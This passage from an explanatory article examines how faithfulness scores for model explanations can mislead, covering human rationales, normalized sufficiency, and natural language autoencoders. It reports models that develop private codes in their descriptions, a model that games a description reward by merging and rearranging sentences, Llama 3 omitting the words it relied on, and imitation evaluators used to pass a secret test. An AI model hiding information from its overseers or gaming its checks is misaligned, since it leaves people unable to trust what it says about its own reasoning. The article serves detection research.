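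One experiment examined Llama 3's explanations of short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. The prompt told Llama to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. Nobody had trained Llama on a faithfulness score for this task, so such omissions can occur without optimizing for one.

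### Human reasons can score badly

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) found that human rationales often don't score well on these metrics. They would if the metrics measured how good a reason is. Across six datasets, the comprehensiveness of human rationales was between about 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT and the most accurate model tested. On five of the six, sufficiency was worse for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler models.

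One example pairs "A man sits on a couch" (shortened here) with "The man is laying down on the couch." The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", a good reason to say the sentences conflict. Comprehensiveness was 0.999, almost perfect, but sufficiency was 0.998, almost as bad as possible. The model's prediction depended on the two words, but the model couldn't reach it from them alone. It may have also relied on the rest of the text, or it may handle two isolated words poorly.

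An empty rationale can have the opposite problem. Annotators who were looking for personal attacks marked nothing in the comment "makes sense. have a good one." The sufficiency of this empty highlight was 0.029, close to perfect, because the model also predicts "no attack" when it receives no text at all. Carton and colleagues correct for this with the difference between the model's output on the full text and on an empty one:

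$$D = m(x) - m(\varnothing)$$

$$\text{normalized sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\text{sufficiency}}{D}, \qquad \text{normalized comprehensiveness} = \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{D}$$

Higher is better for both scores, and an empty highlight now gets a sufficiency of zero. But both scores kept changing as training continued, even after accuracy had settled, so a developer could get a better score just by choosing when to stop training.

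On four of the six datasets, a model trained only on human rationales predicted better from those rationales than a model trained on full texts did. A poor sufficiency score can therefore mean that the model is unused to short extracts, even when the extracts contain enough information.

Because sufficiency also depends on the words outside the rationale, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* proposes renaming it "contextual impact". In one positive review, the model gave a higher probability of "positive" to the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" than to the whole sentence, so the other words had lowered that probability. The paper also found that predictions tended to be correct more often for texts with the worst sufficiency scores than for texts with the best ones, the opposite of the expected result.

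Part of that pattern follows from the arithmetic. The paper measures the probability of the correct label, so if the model gives that label a probability of only 0.10 on a text, sufficiency can't exceed 0.10. The highest, and therefore worst, scores are possible only where the model was confident in the correct answer. But the more general point holds, because a developer can improve sufficiency without changing the highlight, by changing how the model reacts to the surrounding words.

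### Written explanations and private codes

A recent method applies a similar target to written explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct that activity from the description. The score measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original activity. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions became more informative as the score improved, so optimizing it has some benefit.

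But the score can overlook false details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a publicly released pair of these models and changed one claim at a time to a false alternative. The descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction, but only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims made a measurable difference when changed. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive.

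With artificial data, where the correct description was known, the two models developed private codes in all five standard training runs, so the reconstruction depended on false wording. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. L2X's single pixel was the same problem, and it was also found by using an independent evaluator.

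Dingeto also tried rewarding descriptions directly when the reconstruction depended on their content. The reward rose, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The model had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

### Checking the score with a new experiment

Faithfulness scores and approval can both reward the wrong thing, but a developer can check a faithfulness score by running a different experiment on the same model. In the Pixar example, the developer could replace "Pixar" with the name of a less successful studio. Because the new review is a complete text, the detector would pass it to the original classifier, and the probability of "positive" should fall. Highlight B leaves out the studio's name, so it would fail this check despite its perfect scores. New raters could show whether other people also find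 highlight B convincing, but their ratings would add no information about the classifier.

The new experiment has to be a different kind from the one used in training. Deleting words from a fresh set of reviews wouldn't help, because the detector would detect those fragments too. Keeping the details of a test secret may not be enough either. Without access to the EVAL-X evaluator, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it and used their combined votes to choose which words to highlight. Highlights of 50 words or more passed the test. A check also stops being independent once a developer uses it repeatedly to choose between explainers.

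Simple controls would catch some of these failures. Random and empty highlights should score badly, and if they don't, something is wrong with the test or the model. Developers can also freeze the classifier while they train the explainer, which rules out the detector trick. Looking at the explanations also helps, since a person can see that one background pixel doesn't justify classifying an image as a seven.

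For written explanations, Dingeto proposes training the model being explained so that a *probe*, a simple separate classifier, can read certain facts from its internal activity. In one test, an adversary replaced a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the change with the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word. The probe still scored 0.95 at telling true words from false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For a model without the extra training, the score was 0.51. The protection covers only facts that the developer chose in advance, and a probe can show that the model stores a fact but not that the fact affects its answers.
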